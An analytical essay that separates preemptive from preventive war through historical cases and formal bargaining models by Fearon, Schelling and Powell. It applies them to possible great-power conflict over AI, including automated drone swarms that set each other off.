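# Preemptive and preventive war: two causes of first strikes, and which fits conflicts over AI

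## What separates a preemptive strike from a preventive one

Preemptive and preventive wars both begin when a state attacks an enemy it fears. In a preemptive war, the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and that it is better to strike first. In a preventive war, no enemy attack is near, but the attacker expects to become weaker relative to the enemy and would rather fight now than later. Historians find the preventive motive as far back as the Peloponnesian War. Cold War strategists developed much of the theory of preemption because they feared that a crisis might give the United States or the Soviet Union a reason to launch its nuclear weapons first. Both motives now appear in arguments about whether artificial intelligence could lead to war between great powers.

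Both lead to a first strike, meaning the attack that opens a war, and much of the confusion between them starts there. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates them by what the attacker hopes to gain from its timing. A preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, a preventive attacker to fight sooner rather than later. The gain from going first is called first-strike advantage: the difference between a side's prospects in a war that it opens and its prospects in the same war opened by its enemy. It may decide who wins, or it may only spare the attacker some damage. (RAND uses the phrase more loosely, so that it also covers the gain from fighting early. The narrower sense keeps the two motives apart.)

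Prevention is a response to a power shift, an expected change in how well each side would do in a war. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), describes the reasoning of the declining side, the one losing power, as "better now than later". The rising side can prompt this reasoning without overtaking its rival. A limited gain can be enough if it crosses an important military threshold, and Levy's clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. The declining side fears losing a later war, but it also fears that a stronger rival could demand more in negotiations and get it without fighting. According to Levy, leaders who preempt do not want a war but think they have no choice, while leaders who act preventively want one soon because they expect a worse one later.

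Four questions usually tell the motives apart.

| Question | Preemption | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker fear? | An attack that the enemy seems ready to launch | A stronger enemy, which may attack or simply demand more |
| How soon? | Typically hours to weeks | Typically years |
| What does waiting cost? | The enemy lands the first blow | Any later war or negotiation starts from a worse position |
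| Would the attacker still strike if moving first gave no advantage? | No. It would ready its defences and hope that the attack did not come | Yes, so long as it still expected the balance to worsen |

According to RAND, the motive to preempt is weak until an attack is close. Deterrence or luck may avert a distant attack, and a state that fears one can still preempt later if things don't improve. The US Defense Department's definition is stricter and requires "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent attack. RAND reasonably finds this too narrow for analysis, since a government that thinks an attack is likely has the same motive to strike as one that is sure. A preemptive attacker has to judge quickly whether the enemy means to use forces that already exist, while a preventive attacker has to forecast what the enemy will have years from now and roughly how it will behave.

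The last question in the table is probably the most useful, because it does not depend on how soon the threat is expected. A preventive attacker will usually try to achieve surprise, as any attacker would, but it would still have its reason for war if moving first brought no benefit. If the balance of power stopped shifting, the preventive motive would disappear while the preemptive one would remain.

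### Israel in 1967 and in 1981

The standard example of preemption is the Six-Day War. In May 1967 the Soviet Union warned Egypt that Israeli brigades were massing to invade Syria. An Egyptian envoy found no sign of them, but by then Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had started moving troops into the Sinai peninsula. He then demanded that the United Nations force there withdraw, and he closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as a cause for war. Israel mobilised and spent about three weeks seeking a diplomatic solution through Washington. Its air force had a plan ready to destroy Egypt's aircraft on the ground, and its prime minister, Levi Eshkol, thought the opening minutes of a war would decide it, depending on which side hit the other's airfields first. On June 5 Israel carried out the plan. The attack destroyed about 80 percent of the warplanes of Egypt, Syria and Jordan,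 according to Ersun Kurtulus's *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (2007). RAND calls the war arguably the only unambiguously preemptive one of the last century.

Historians dispute whether an Arab attack was near in 1967, and whether Israel's leaders acted because they thought it was. RAND itself quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who reports general agreement that Nasser neither wanted nor planned a war. Roland Popp, as summarised in an essay at E-International Relations, argues that Israeli leaders saw the closing of the straits as an opportunity to change the status quo. Kurtulus argues that leaders' beliefs are hard to verify and that any government that attacks has an incentive to call its attack preemptive. He therefore looks for material conditions instead: an acute crisis with both armies on high alert, offensive weapons on both sides that are vulnerable to attack, and rough parity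 in offensive strength. He concludes that the 1967 case did not meet all of them.

His suspicion of official statements is fair. The Israeli cabinet's decision declared that three Arab armies stood ready for an attack that threatened the country's existence, but a cabinet that wanted war for other reasons might have written the same. The parity condition is harder to accept. RAND points out that a weaker state that is sure a stronger one will attack may see striking first as its only way to make up the difference, and that is preemption by any ordinary meaning of the word. Israel's first-strike advantage was enormous, whichever side of the dispute is right. Its fear of imminent attack is doubtful, and the weaker that fear was, the more 1967 looks like opportunism or prevention.

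Six years later Israel had better warning and did not preempt. On the night of October 5, 1973, a trusted Egyptian source reported that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The chief of staff wanted to bomb Syrian missile sites and airfields first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused despite the military advantage of going first, mainly because she expected to lose American help if Israel fired the first shot.

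The usual example of prevention is Israel's raid on Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Israeli intelligence estimated in 1979 that Iraq could have a crude nuclear device ready to test by 1985. Israeli leaders did not think an Iraqi attack was close, but they thought that a few bombs could destroy a country as small as Israel, that Saddam Hussein might be reckless enough to use them, and that Israel's own nuclear arsenal might not deter him. Diplomacy in Paris had failed, and so had sabotage. In October 1980 the cabinet voted ten to six for an air strike, and on June 7, 1981 eight F-16s destroyed the reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought the raid had delayed an Iraqi bomb by five years.

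Few doubt that the motive was preventive, but people disagree about whether the raid worked and whether the danger was as large as Israel believed. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made in a year if Iraq had evaded all inspection. The CIA put it at one kilogram, the Iraqis at about two, the French at about four and the Israelis at about eight. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs five kilograms, so Iraq would have needed between about one and five years of undetected production to make enough for a bomb. Reiter doubts that production could have gone undetected. Diverting enough for a single weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day.

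After the raid Saddam put more resources into the nuclear effort and hid it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, goes further than Reiter in finding that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but less far in finding that it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability anyway. Prevention always rests on a forecast, and here the forecast was shaky both on how fast Iraq would have grown stronger if left alone and on what it would do once attacked.

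### Mixed motives, opportunism and accident

Preemptive and preventive motives often occur together. When Israel's cabinet voted to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, an Iraqi bomb was still years off, but Israeli leaders expected the reactor to be fuelled and running in about nine months, by July 1981. Bombing it after that would have spread fallout over Iraqi civilians. RAND likens this time pressure to that of preemption, but the motive was still preventive because Israel was trying to strike before the reactor was fuelled, not before an Iraqi attack.

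Germany in 1914 is a harder case because its leaders had both motives. Their preventive motive came from the belief that Russia was industrialising so fast that by about 1917 Germany might lose a war against Russia and France together, while Austria-Hungary, its one major ally, kept weakening. (RAND notes that they overestimated Russian growth, but they acted on what they believed.) The July crisis added a preemptive motive, because German plans depended on beating France before Russia could finish mobilising, and most general staffs in Europe thought that attackers would overwhelm defenders. Yet Levy points out that German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so as to shift the blame. They would hardly have done that if they had valued moving first above everything, which suggests that the preventive motive weighed more.

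Because of cases like this, Levy treats prevention as a motive or strategy rather than a type of war. He knows of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. For similar reasons, RAND places both motives on a continuum it calls anticipatory attack. One motive can also produce the other in the opposing state. If a rising state suspects that its declining rival is planning a preventive attack, it has a reason to preempt.

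Neither motive covers opportunistic aggression, where a state attacks because the victim is weak or in the way. The boundary between prevention and opportunism depends on how one defines prevention. RAND counts an attack as preventive only if the attacker fears that the enemy will otherwise attack it later. It therefore excludes Pearl Harbor, because Japan struck in 1941 to keep the United States from interfering with its conquest of Southeast Asia. Levy requires only a military response to an adverse shift in military power, and he cites Pearl Harbor as a good example of a gamble driven by expected decline. The wider definition is more useful for AI, because a state may fear a rival's future demands as much as its future weapons. Its drawback is that an attacker's own account of its motive proves little, since most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting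 preventively, according to an article published by the Carnegie Council.

Accidental war, in the strict sense, begins with something no leader decided, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. A false alarm falls between accidental war and deliberate preemption, because leaders do order a strike, but to forestall an attack that was never coming. Kurtulus classifies the result as unintentional rather than preemptive war, since good intelligence would have prevented it but may set off a true preemptive war. If wars are classified by motive, the false alarm belongs with preemption, because the leaders feared an attack and thought it better to move first. Both usages are defensible, but anyone counting preemptive wars has to choose one.

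### Why two sides might fail to strike a deal

Fear alone does not explain a war. Fighting uses up lives and money, so two sides can normally divide whatever they dispute peacefully in some way that leaves both better off than a war would. The set of such divisions is the bargaining range. Suppose two states contest a province, and each thinks it has an even chance of winning it by force. Splitting the province in half gives each state what it could expect from the war, without the loss of lives and money.

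A first-strike advantage narrows that range because each side compares any offer with a war in which it strikes first, even though only one of them can. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, preemptive war occurs when the advantage of striking first outweighs the costs of war. At that point, no division is left that both sides prefer to fighting. A smaller advantage still narrows the range, which makes it easier for another cause to start a war.

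A power shift can lead to preventive war through a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because at least one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing can hold that side to its word. The rising side may sincerely offer to accept today's division. But the declining side knows that its rival could demand more once it is stronger, so even a generous offer is worth little. Preemption involves a commitment problem over a shorter period, because in a crisis neither side can bind itself not to strike immediately. Formal models define both problems precisely, and Levy counts the commitment problem among only two or three ways in which rational states end up fighting.

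Cold War strategists called the absence of preemptive pressure crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, even if it fears attack. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter of RAND warned that basing American bombers close to the Soviet Union undermined it, because they would be a tempting target in a confrontation. The remedy was a secure second-strike force, a nuclear force that can absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Both superpowers eventually built one, with missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Weapons aimed at the other side's weapons weaken crisis stability, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war has a reason to fire them before then.

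A secure second-strike capability reduces the incentive for preventive war less than it reduces the incentive for preemption. A state that has one has less to fear from decline. But a rising rival is most vulnerable while it is still developing its first nuclear force. American leaders considered attacking the Soviet Union in the decade after 1945, and China in 1963 and 1964, for that reason, but they chose deterrence both times.

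Fears of war over AI divide in the same way. In the preemptive version, automated weapons and cyberattacks give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and they act too fast for leaders to wait and see. In the preventive version, a state is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and a rival attacks while it still can because it expects to be powerless afterwards. What governments ought to do depends partly on which motive fits such conflicts better. If the danger is preemption, they can protect their forces and slow their decisions down, so that waiting is less dangerous. Those measures do little for a state that expects to be permanently outclassed within three years, which needs limits it can verify or a share in what the leader gains. A measure that helps with one danger can even worsen the other. A rising state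 that moves its data centres underground has less to lose from a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first in a crisis, but its rival then has a deadline to attack before the move is finished, much as Israel had a deadline at Osirak.

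## How each motive can defeat a bargain both sides prefer to war

Game theorists have worked out exact conditions under which two states will fight even though both would rather divide what they dispute. The standard models come from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon accepts that many wars start because leaders hide their strength or exaggerate their resolve, but he excludes that cause from his models of preemption and prevention by assuming that each state knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants. If the states in these models still fight, the cause is a commitment problem.

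Suppose again that two evenly matched states, A and B, contest a province worth 1 to each of them, and that each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If neither motive is present, each state can expect 0.4 from a war. A will accept any share of the province of at least 0.4, and B will accept any division that gives A at most 0.6, so the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width, 0.2, is the two sides' combined loss from fighting.

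### When striking first changes the odds

Fearon introduces preemption with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot when the other turns around. In many other situations, repeated dealings make cooperation possible because each side can punish the other for cheating, but here the side that is cheated is killed and can't retaliate.

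To turn this into a model of war, Fearon lets A's chance of winning depend on who attacks. A wins with probability p_f if it attacks first and with probability p_s if B does. Its first-strike advantage is the difference, p_f − p_s. The costs of war are c_A and c_B. A will keep to a peaceful division only if its share is at least what it could get by attacking first, which is p_f − c_A. B makes the same comparison. If B attacks first it wins with probability 1 − p_s and pays c_B, so it will keep to the division only if A's share is no more than p_s + c_B. A division that satisfies both exists only if

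p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

In words, the first-strike advantage must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war. The table applies this condition to the province, with a cost of 0.1 for each side.

| A's chance if it attacks first | A's chance if B attacks first | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
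| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

A first-strike advantage of 0.1 halves the range, and an advantage of 0.3 eliminates it. In the last row, each side would demand 0.55 of the province to refrain from attacking, and the two demands add up to 1.1, more than the whole province.

Even when the first-strike advantage is large, there are still many divisions that both sides prefer to the war they would actually get. The two sides cannot both strike first. If they attack at the same moment, or if chance decides who lands the first blow, each can expect only 0.4, so both would do better with half the province each. But a state holding half could get 0.55 by attacking while the other kept the peace, so each has a reason to break that agreement. Fearon therefore uses the term "de facto" bargaining range for the range in the table, meaning the divisions that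 neither side has a reason to break, and a large first-strike advantage removes these.

The result also depends on what kind of advantage the attacker has. Fearon finds that if attacking costs less than defending but does not change the odds, the range narrows but no commitment problem arises. For example, if the odds stay even and the cost of war falls from 0.1 to 0.02 for whichever side attacks, the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. It cannot close while attacking has any cost. An offensive technology can even widen the range if it makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, because states that care above all about survival will then fear war more. By this reasoning, a new weapon that spares the attacker some losses is much less dangerous than one that determines who wins.

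Fearon doubts that an empty bargaining range alone has ever caused a war. In July 1914 European leaders seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. If the advantage had been large enough to rule out every deal, it would have done so in 1913 too. Leaders also started to worry about it only late in the crisis, and until the end they weighed it against the political damage of being seen to attack. This objection might not apply to a first-strike advantage that appears suddenly, because the states would not have lived at peace with it before. Otherwise, something else must cause the crisis, which the first-strike advantage then makes harder to settle.

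### How doubts feed on each other

One such cause could be fear itself. A homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but the homeowner may fear that the burglar will, the burglar may fear that the homeowner fears this, and so on until someone fires. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear really builds up like this between people who think clearly, with small initial probabilities of attack growing through a "multiplier" as each side takes the other's fear into account. His chapter on the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) gives an answer that many who invoke the idea would not expect.

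In Schelling's basic model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Unlike the gunslingers, both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, so neither would attack if it were sure the other would not. Schelling then gives each side some probability of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality, a mistake, or a real preference for war that the other side had failed to see. Both sides know both probabilities.

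Suppose each side has a 0.2 probability of attacking without good reason. A state that means to keep the peace can then expect 0.64, and one that decides to attack can expect 0.4, so both keep the peace. That risk lowers what each can expect, but their doubts do not grow. When each probability is 0.8, keeping the peace is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack at once. Either both sides keep the peace or both attack. If a surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, a state should hold back as long as the probability that the other attacks without good reason is below 1 − h. Once one side's probability is over that limit, its rival attacks in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks as well. If both are under the limit, each can see that the other has no reason to strike, so fear of the other's fear does not make war more likely.

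Small doubts can still cause war. Each side can tolerate a doubt of almost one half when h is 0.5, but when h is 0.9, a doubt of just over one in ten is enough to make both attack. The first-strike advantage determines how much doubt the two sides can tolerate without attacking, but a doubt below that limit doesn't grow into one above it.

Schelling did find ways that fears can multiply. If two people might shoot from nerves, and each gets more nervous as the other looks more nervous, they can frighten each other into firing. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly, since more of its members will favour attack as the danger seems to grow. The most important case arises when rational leaders depend on an imperfect warning system. The system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and unless the state spends more, reducing one error increases the other.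 A state that thinks an attack more likely will accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. But a false alarm may lead that state to attack, so its rival is now in more danger and has the same reason to accept more false alarms.

Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each responds to a rise of one percentage point in its danger by accepting half a point more risk of attacking by mistake. An initial rise of one point on one side then ends as about 1.3 points there and 0.7 on the other. The sequence converges because each reaction is smaller than the one before. If each side responded to every point with more than a point of its own, the danger would keep growing until one of them attacked or something else stopped it. (The reaction can also go the other way: if the rival's alertness makes it harder to surprise, a mistaken attack on it costs more, and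 a state may become more careful.)

Both sides would gain from making their systems less sensitive, but an agreement to do so is hard to check because an inspector at a radar station cannot see how much evidence a commander will demand before acting. Schelling therefore looked for changes the other side could see. A state might openly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or a rich state might pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the second measure to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since they cannot do business without it.

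The political scientist Robert Powell goes further in separating first-strike advantages from instability. His *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) identifies four general conditions under which a nuclear crisis is completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and argues that strategists have focused too narrowly on that advantage. Fearon also cites him for the view that rational adversaries do not fall into a spiral of reciprocal fear. Schelling's results support most of this. The spiral can start only if someone's fear changes the chance that they attack without their first deciding that attacking is best. Faulty warning systems could realistically cause this, but the argument that spiralling fear leads to preemptive war is only as strong as the evidence that real warning systems work that way.

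### When one side is about to grow stronger

A model of prevention has to run over time, because the declining side compares a war now with the deals it can expect later. In Fearon's version, the disputed prize yields benefits worth 1 in every period. In each period A, the rising side, demands a share, x, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. Both sides value a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now. With δ = 0.9, benefits of 1 in every period are worth 10 in total.

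A's chance of winning is p_1 in the first period. It then rises to p_2 and stays there. If B fights at once, it can expect

(1 − p_1)/(1 − δ) − c_B.

If B waits, A will use its new strength. From the second period on it demands as much as B will accept without fighting, which is x_2 = p_2 + c_B(1 − δ). The most A can do to make up for this in advance is to let B have everything in the first period. So the best that B can get from waiting is

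1 + δ(1 − x_2)/(1 − δ).

B attacks if war is worth more than that. Putting x_2 into the second expression and simplifying gives Fearon's condition for preventive war:

δp_2 − p_1 > c_B(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, p_1 = 0.4 and c_B = 1, the right-hand side is 0.01. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.005, which is below 0.01, so a deal is possible. If it rises to 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.14, which is above it, so B attacks.

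| A's chance after the shift | B's share in later periods | B's best total from waiting | B's total from attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 5.05 | 5.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.70 | 5.00 |

In the first row, B's later share is worth 4.5 from the second period on, or 4.05 today. Adding the 1 that B could get in the first period makes 5.05, slightly more than war is worth to B. A can therefore keep the peace, but only by giving B 95 percent of the first period's benefits. With these numbers, any rise to more than about 0.456 leads to war. In the second row, B's later share is worth only 2.7 today, so B would still prefer war even if A gave it all of the first period's benefits.

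Both sides would do better than in war if A could commit to taking only 45 percent of the benefits forever. B would get 5.5 instead of the 5 it expects from war, and A would get 4.5 instead of 4 minus its own costs. But B knows that A will be able to demand 70 percent from the second period on, and that B will give in. B also cannot commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. If it could, A's growth would not improve the terms A could get, and B would have no reason to fight now.

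Levy's declining side fears both a later war and later demands. In Fearon's model, fear of the demands alone is enough to cause war, and the declining state, B, never expects an attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great leverage over a country that depended on oil. The two states in the model also agree about who is stronger and by how much, and that agreement is part of the reason for war.

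In Fearon's account of 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary from within. Russia, fearing a preventive attack, might have wished to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to adopt one. Fearon argues that this inability to commit made German leaders more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it was enough to cause the war, since these leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

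If the rising side can give up or share some of its new strength, it may have good reason to do so, because it avoids an attack. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have made a related argument about arms programmes that a rival can observe. People who apply Fearon's work to AI do not always distinguish the two motives. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses his commitment problem to argue that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war before one state develops artificial superintelligence, though a war to stop a rival from developing it would normally be preventive.

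### When the shift is slow

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as before, but in ten equal steps of 0.02, one in each period. At the first step δp_2 − p_1 is 0.9 × 0.42 − 0.40, or −0.022, which is below the limit of 0.01, and it is lower still at every later step. A can now keep B from attacking by giving it a little extra in each period to make up for the strength it is about to lose. B gets 68 percent of the benefits in the first period, and its share falls by two points a period to 50 percent. When the rise is over, B's share drops to 30 percent, but by then B is too weak to do better by fighting.

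Colin Krainin, another political scientist, showed that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. The ten-step deal works partly because the two states care so little about the distant future. At δ = 0.9, a benefit ten periods away is worth only about a third of the same benefit today, so most of B's eventual loss hardly counts.

More patient states can end up at war over the same ten steps. If δ is 0.99 and war destroys a tenth of the prize, whoever wins, B can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the prize from fighting now. Under the most generous peace that A could be trusted to keep, B gets everything until the rise is complete, and after that A takes only what it could expect to win by force. That share would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is worth about 0.49 today. This leaves 0.51 for B, less than it can expect from war, so B attacks at once.

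The ten steps together leave too little for B, because each transfer has to come out of benefits that A will later be strong enough to take back. No single step would have done this. If A's rise stopped after the first step, A could win 0.42 × 0.9, or about 0.38, and the most generous peace would leave B with about 0.63. (In Fearon's game, with the same patience and a loss to B from war equal to a tenth of the prize, B would attack over the first step alone, because the rising side keeps the whole gain from avoiding war.) Whether a shift counts as slow therefore depends on how long it will go on and how much governments care about where it ends, as well as on how much changes each year.

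### One mechanism behind both motives

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preemption and prevention are one commitment problem rather than two. In both, he writes, a large and rapid shift in power makes it impossible for one side to promise the other enough to avoid war.

His argument starts from what each side could secure by fighting. Call this M_A for A and M_B for B, and let T be the total value of the prize over time. A expects to be stronger in the next period. To stop B from attacking now, A has to offer it at least M_B. It can give B the whole of the current period's benefits, but it can't credibly promise to live on less in future than it could then take by force. If the most that A can credibly offer is less than M_B, there is war. Rearranged, this becomes

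δM_A(next period) − M_A(now) > T − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left-hand side is how much A's position improves. The right-hand side is what the two sides save by not fighting, which Powell calls the bargaining surplus. War follows when the shift in a single period is larger than the surplus. Such a large shift is not necessary for war, since a series of smaller shifts can also use up the surplus, as the ten-step example shows.

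The condition applies directly to prevention. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides are very patient and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

Powell treats preemption as a power shift too, though the fit is less direct. In his model, each side's chance of winning is higher by f if it attacks first and lower by f if its enemy does, so the first-strike advantage is 2f. The sides take turns, and if B uses its turn to make or consider an offer instead of attacking, A gets the chance to strike first. A's chance of winning then rises from p − f to p + f, a shift of 2f against B. If both sides are patient, war is certain when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If that share is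 a fifth, the first-strike advantage has to exceed 25 percentage points, the same limit as before.

Powell's argument explains why a state that does not want war might refuse even a day of negotiations, and why the costs of war restrain both motives. It also covers a third problem that Fearon describes, in which a concession itself makes the side that receives it more powerful. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use whatever they gave him to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell points out that states can settle such disputes gradually if small concessions change their relative strength only slightly. The danger arises when a concession would shift the balance abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

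But treating both motives as shifts in power hides differences between them. In a preventive war only the declining side has a reason to attack, while a first-strike advantage can give both sides a reason at the same moment. The shift that Powell finds in preemption also isn't part of a lasting trend. If B declines to attack, the initiative passes to A, and if A also declines, it passes back to B, with neither side any stronger than before. The two motives also involve different fears. The declining side in Fearon's model fears a worse peace later, while a state considering preemption fears that it will fight at a disadvantage if the other side strikes first.

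The two motives also differ in timing. The next turn in a crisis may come within hours, so a government will hardly discount what it stands to lose by then. A power shift may take ten years, and a government that cares little about the distant future may accept it. Slowing the rising side down can therefore prevent a preventive war, as the ten-step example shows, but it does not change a first-strike advantage. Powell also assumes that both sides know everything relevant about each other, which excludes the false alarms that drive the most convincing version of reciprocal fear. His unification is persuasive about why deals fail, but how to rescue one still depends on which kind of shift is causing the failure.

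Powell also describes a path to war that requires no shift in power. Most bargaining models include the cost of fighting but treat armies as free. If two states together spend 20 percent of their resources every year to deter each other, and a war would destroy 15 percent, at least one of them may prefer to fight, since the winner could disarm and keep the savings. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Such a war resembles a preventive one because the attacker acts now to escape a later burden, but it could happen even if the two states' relative strength never changed.

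### When a small first-strike advantage meets a power shift

Even a small first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse, because it narrows the range of bargains that both sides prefer to war. Fearon suggests that in 1914, the belief that striking first gave an advantage meant that relatively few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

A first-strike advantage can also force a state to hide the strength that might have won it a deal. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chances of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and they made no real concessions even though Japan was willing to compromise. Japanese intelligence clearly understood Russian weaknesses in the region. Telling the Russians how Japan meant to exploit those weaknesses might have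 persuaded the tsar to bargain, but it would also have helped him prepare.

A first-strike advantage combined with a power shift is the most relevant case for comparing the two motives. Fearon makes his point about narrowing only in general terms, but Powell's setup allows an exact answer for this case. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.55 if neither side has the advantage of surprise. Both sides are patient, so what happens during the shift hardly matters to them. They need a division that B will accept today, before its odds in a war worsen, and that A will still accept after it has grown stronger. In the table, a first-strike advantage of 0.15 means each side's chance of winning is 0.075 higher if it attacks and 0.075 lower if it is attacked.

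| First-strike advantage | Shares for A that are safe from attack today | Shares for A that are safe after the shift | Shares that are safe throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| 0.15 | 0.38 to 0.46 | 0.50 to 0.58 | None |

In the first row, the shift moves the range upwards, but the old and new ranges still overlap, so a division that gives A 48 percent would last. In the second row, the shift is the same size, but each range is less than half as wide, so the two don't overlap. B would rather attack today than let A have more than 46 percent, and after the shift A would rather attack than accept less than 50 percent.

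The two dangers add up in this setup. War follows when Δ + 2f is greater than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the example. A power shift of 0.15 or a first-strike advantage of 0.15 is safe by itself, but together they come to 0.30. It is hard to say whether the resulting war would be preemptive or preventive, because B would not attack if either moving first brought no advantage or A had stopped growing. If both sides protected their forces well enough to cut the first-strike advantage to less than 0.10, they could reach a lasting deal even though A went on to gain its full 15 points. No amount of protection would be enough if A were going to gain 30 points.

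## The view that machine speed and cyber weapons make preemption the main danger

Many analysts of military AI worry most about a crisis in which computers make it dangerous to wait. Altmann and Sauer (2017) gave an early and forceful version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, which discusses weapons that, once switched on, choose and attack targets without further human input. They concluded that swarms of such weapons would give states a "strong incentive to seize the advantage of being the first on the offensive". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out a similar argument about nuclear forces but also gives reasons to doubt it.

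In Fearon's model, a peaceful deal exists as long as the first-strike advantage, p_f − p_s, does not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war, c_A + c_B. New weapons can eliminate that deal by raising A's chance of winning when it attacks first (p_f), by lowering its chance when B attacks first (p_s), or by lowering the attacker's costs. They can also cause a war through a malfunction or a misunderstanding, without changing any of these terms. Many fears about machine-speed warfare, in which automated systems detect, decide and respond faster than people can review, are about wars that start this way.

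### Automated forces that set each other off

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two states have placed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Neither government has decided to fight, but each has allowed its swarm to fire without an operator's approval, because a drone that waits several seconds for approval may be destroyed first.

The exchange might then begin when sunlight glints off one of A's drones and B's software classifies the flash as the flame of a rocket. With a fraction of a second to respond, the software scatters B's drones to protect them. A's programmers have set their software to treat sudden, unexpected movements as signs of attack, so A's swarm fires. B's drones are now under real attack and would be lost anyway if they held fire, so B's software counter-attacks with all of them. By the time an officer on either side has looked at a screen,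 both sides have losses, and both have data showing that the other behaved aggressively first. Their governments still have to decide whether to go to war, but they have already lost part of their forces and have good reason to expect more attacks.

Analysts often call this a "flash war", a term that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, did much to popularise. It alludes to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped cause a plunge in American share prices. Altmann and Sauer also cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. According to Schelling, a spiral runs away only if each reaction is larger than the one that provoked it. It is hard to show that governments react this way, but programmers can easily make software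 do so by mistake. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading in 2010, but no authority could suspend a battle between two hostile swarms. Neither side can test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because it would need the enemy's software.

Existing technology could produce the same result. Erskine and Miller (2026), who consider only such technology in *Computer says, “war”*, think that encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or automated replies to cyberattacks, could in effect leave a machine to decide whether to start a conflict.

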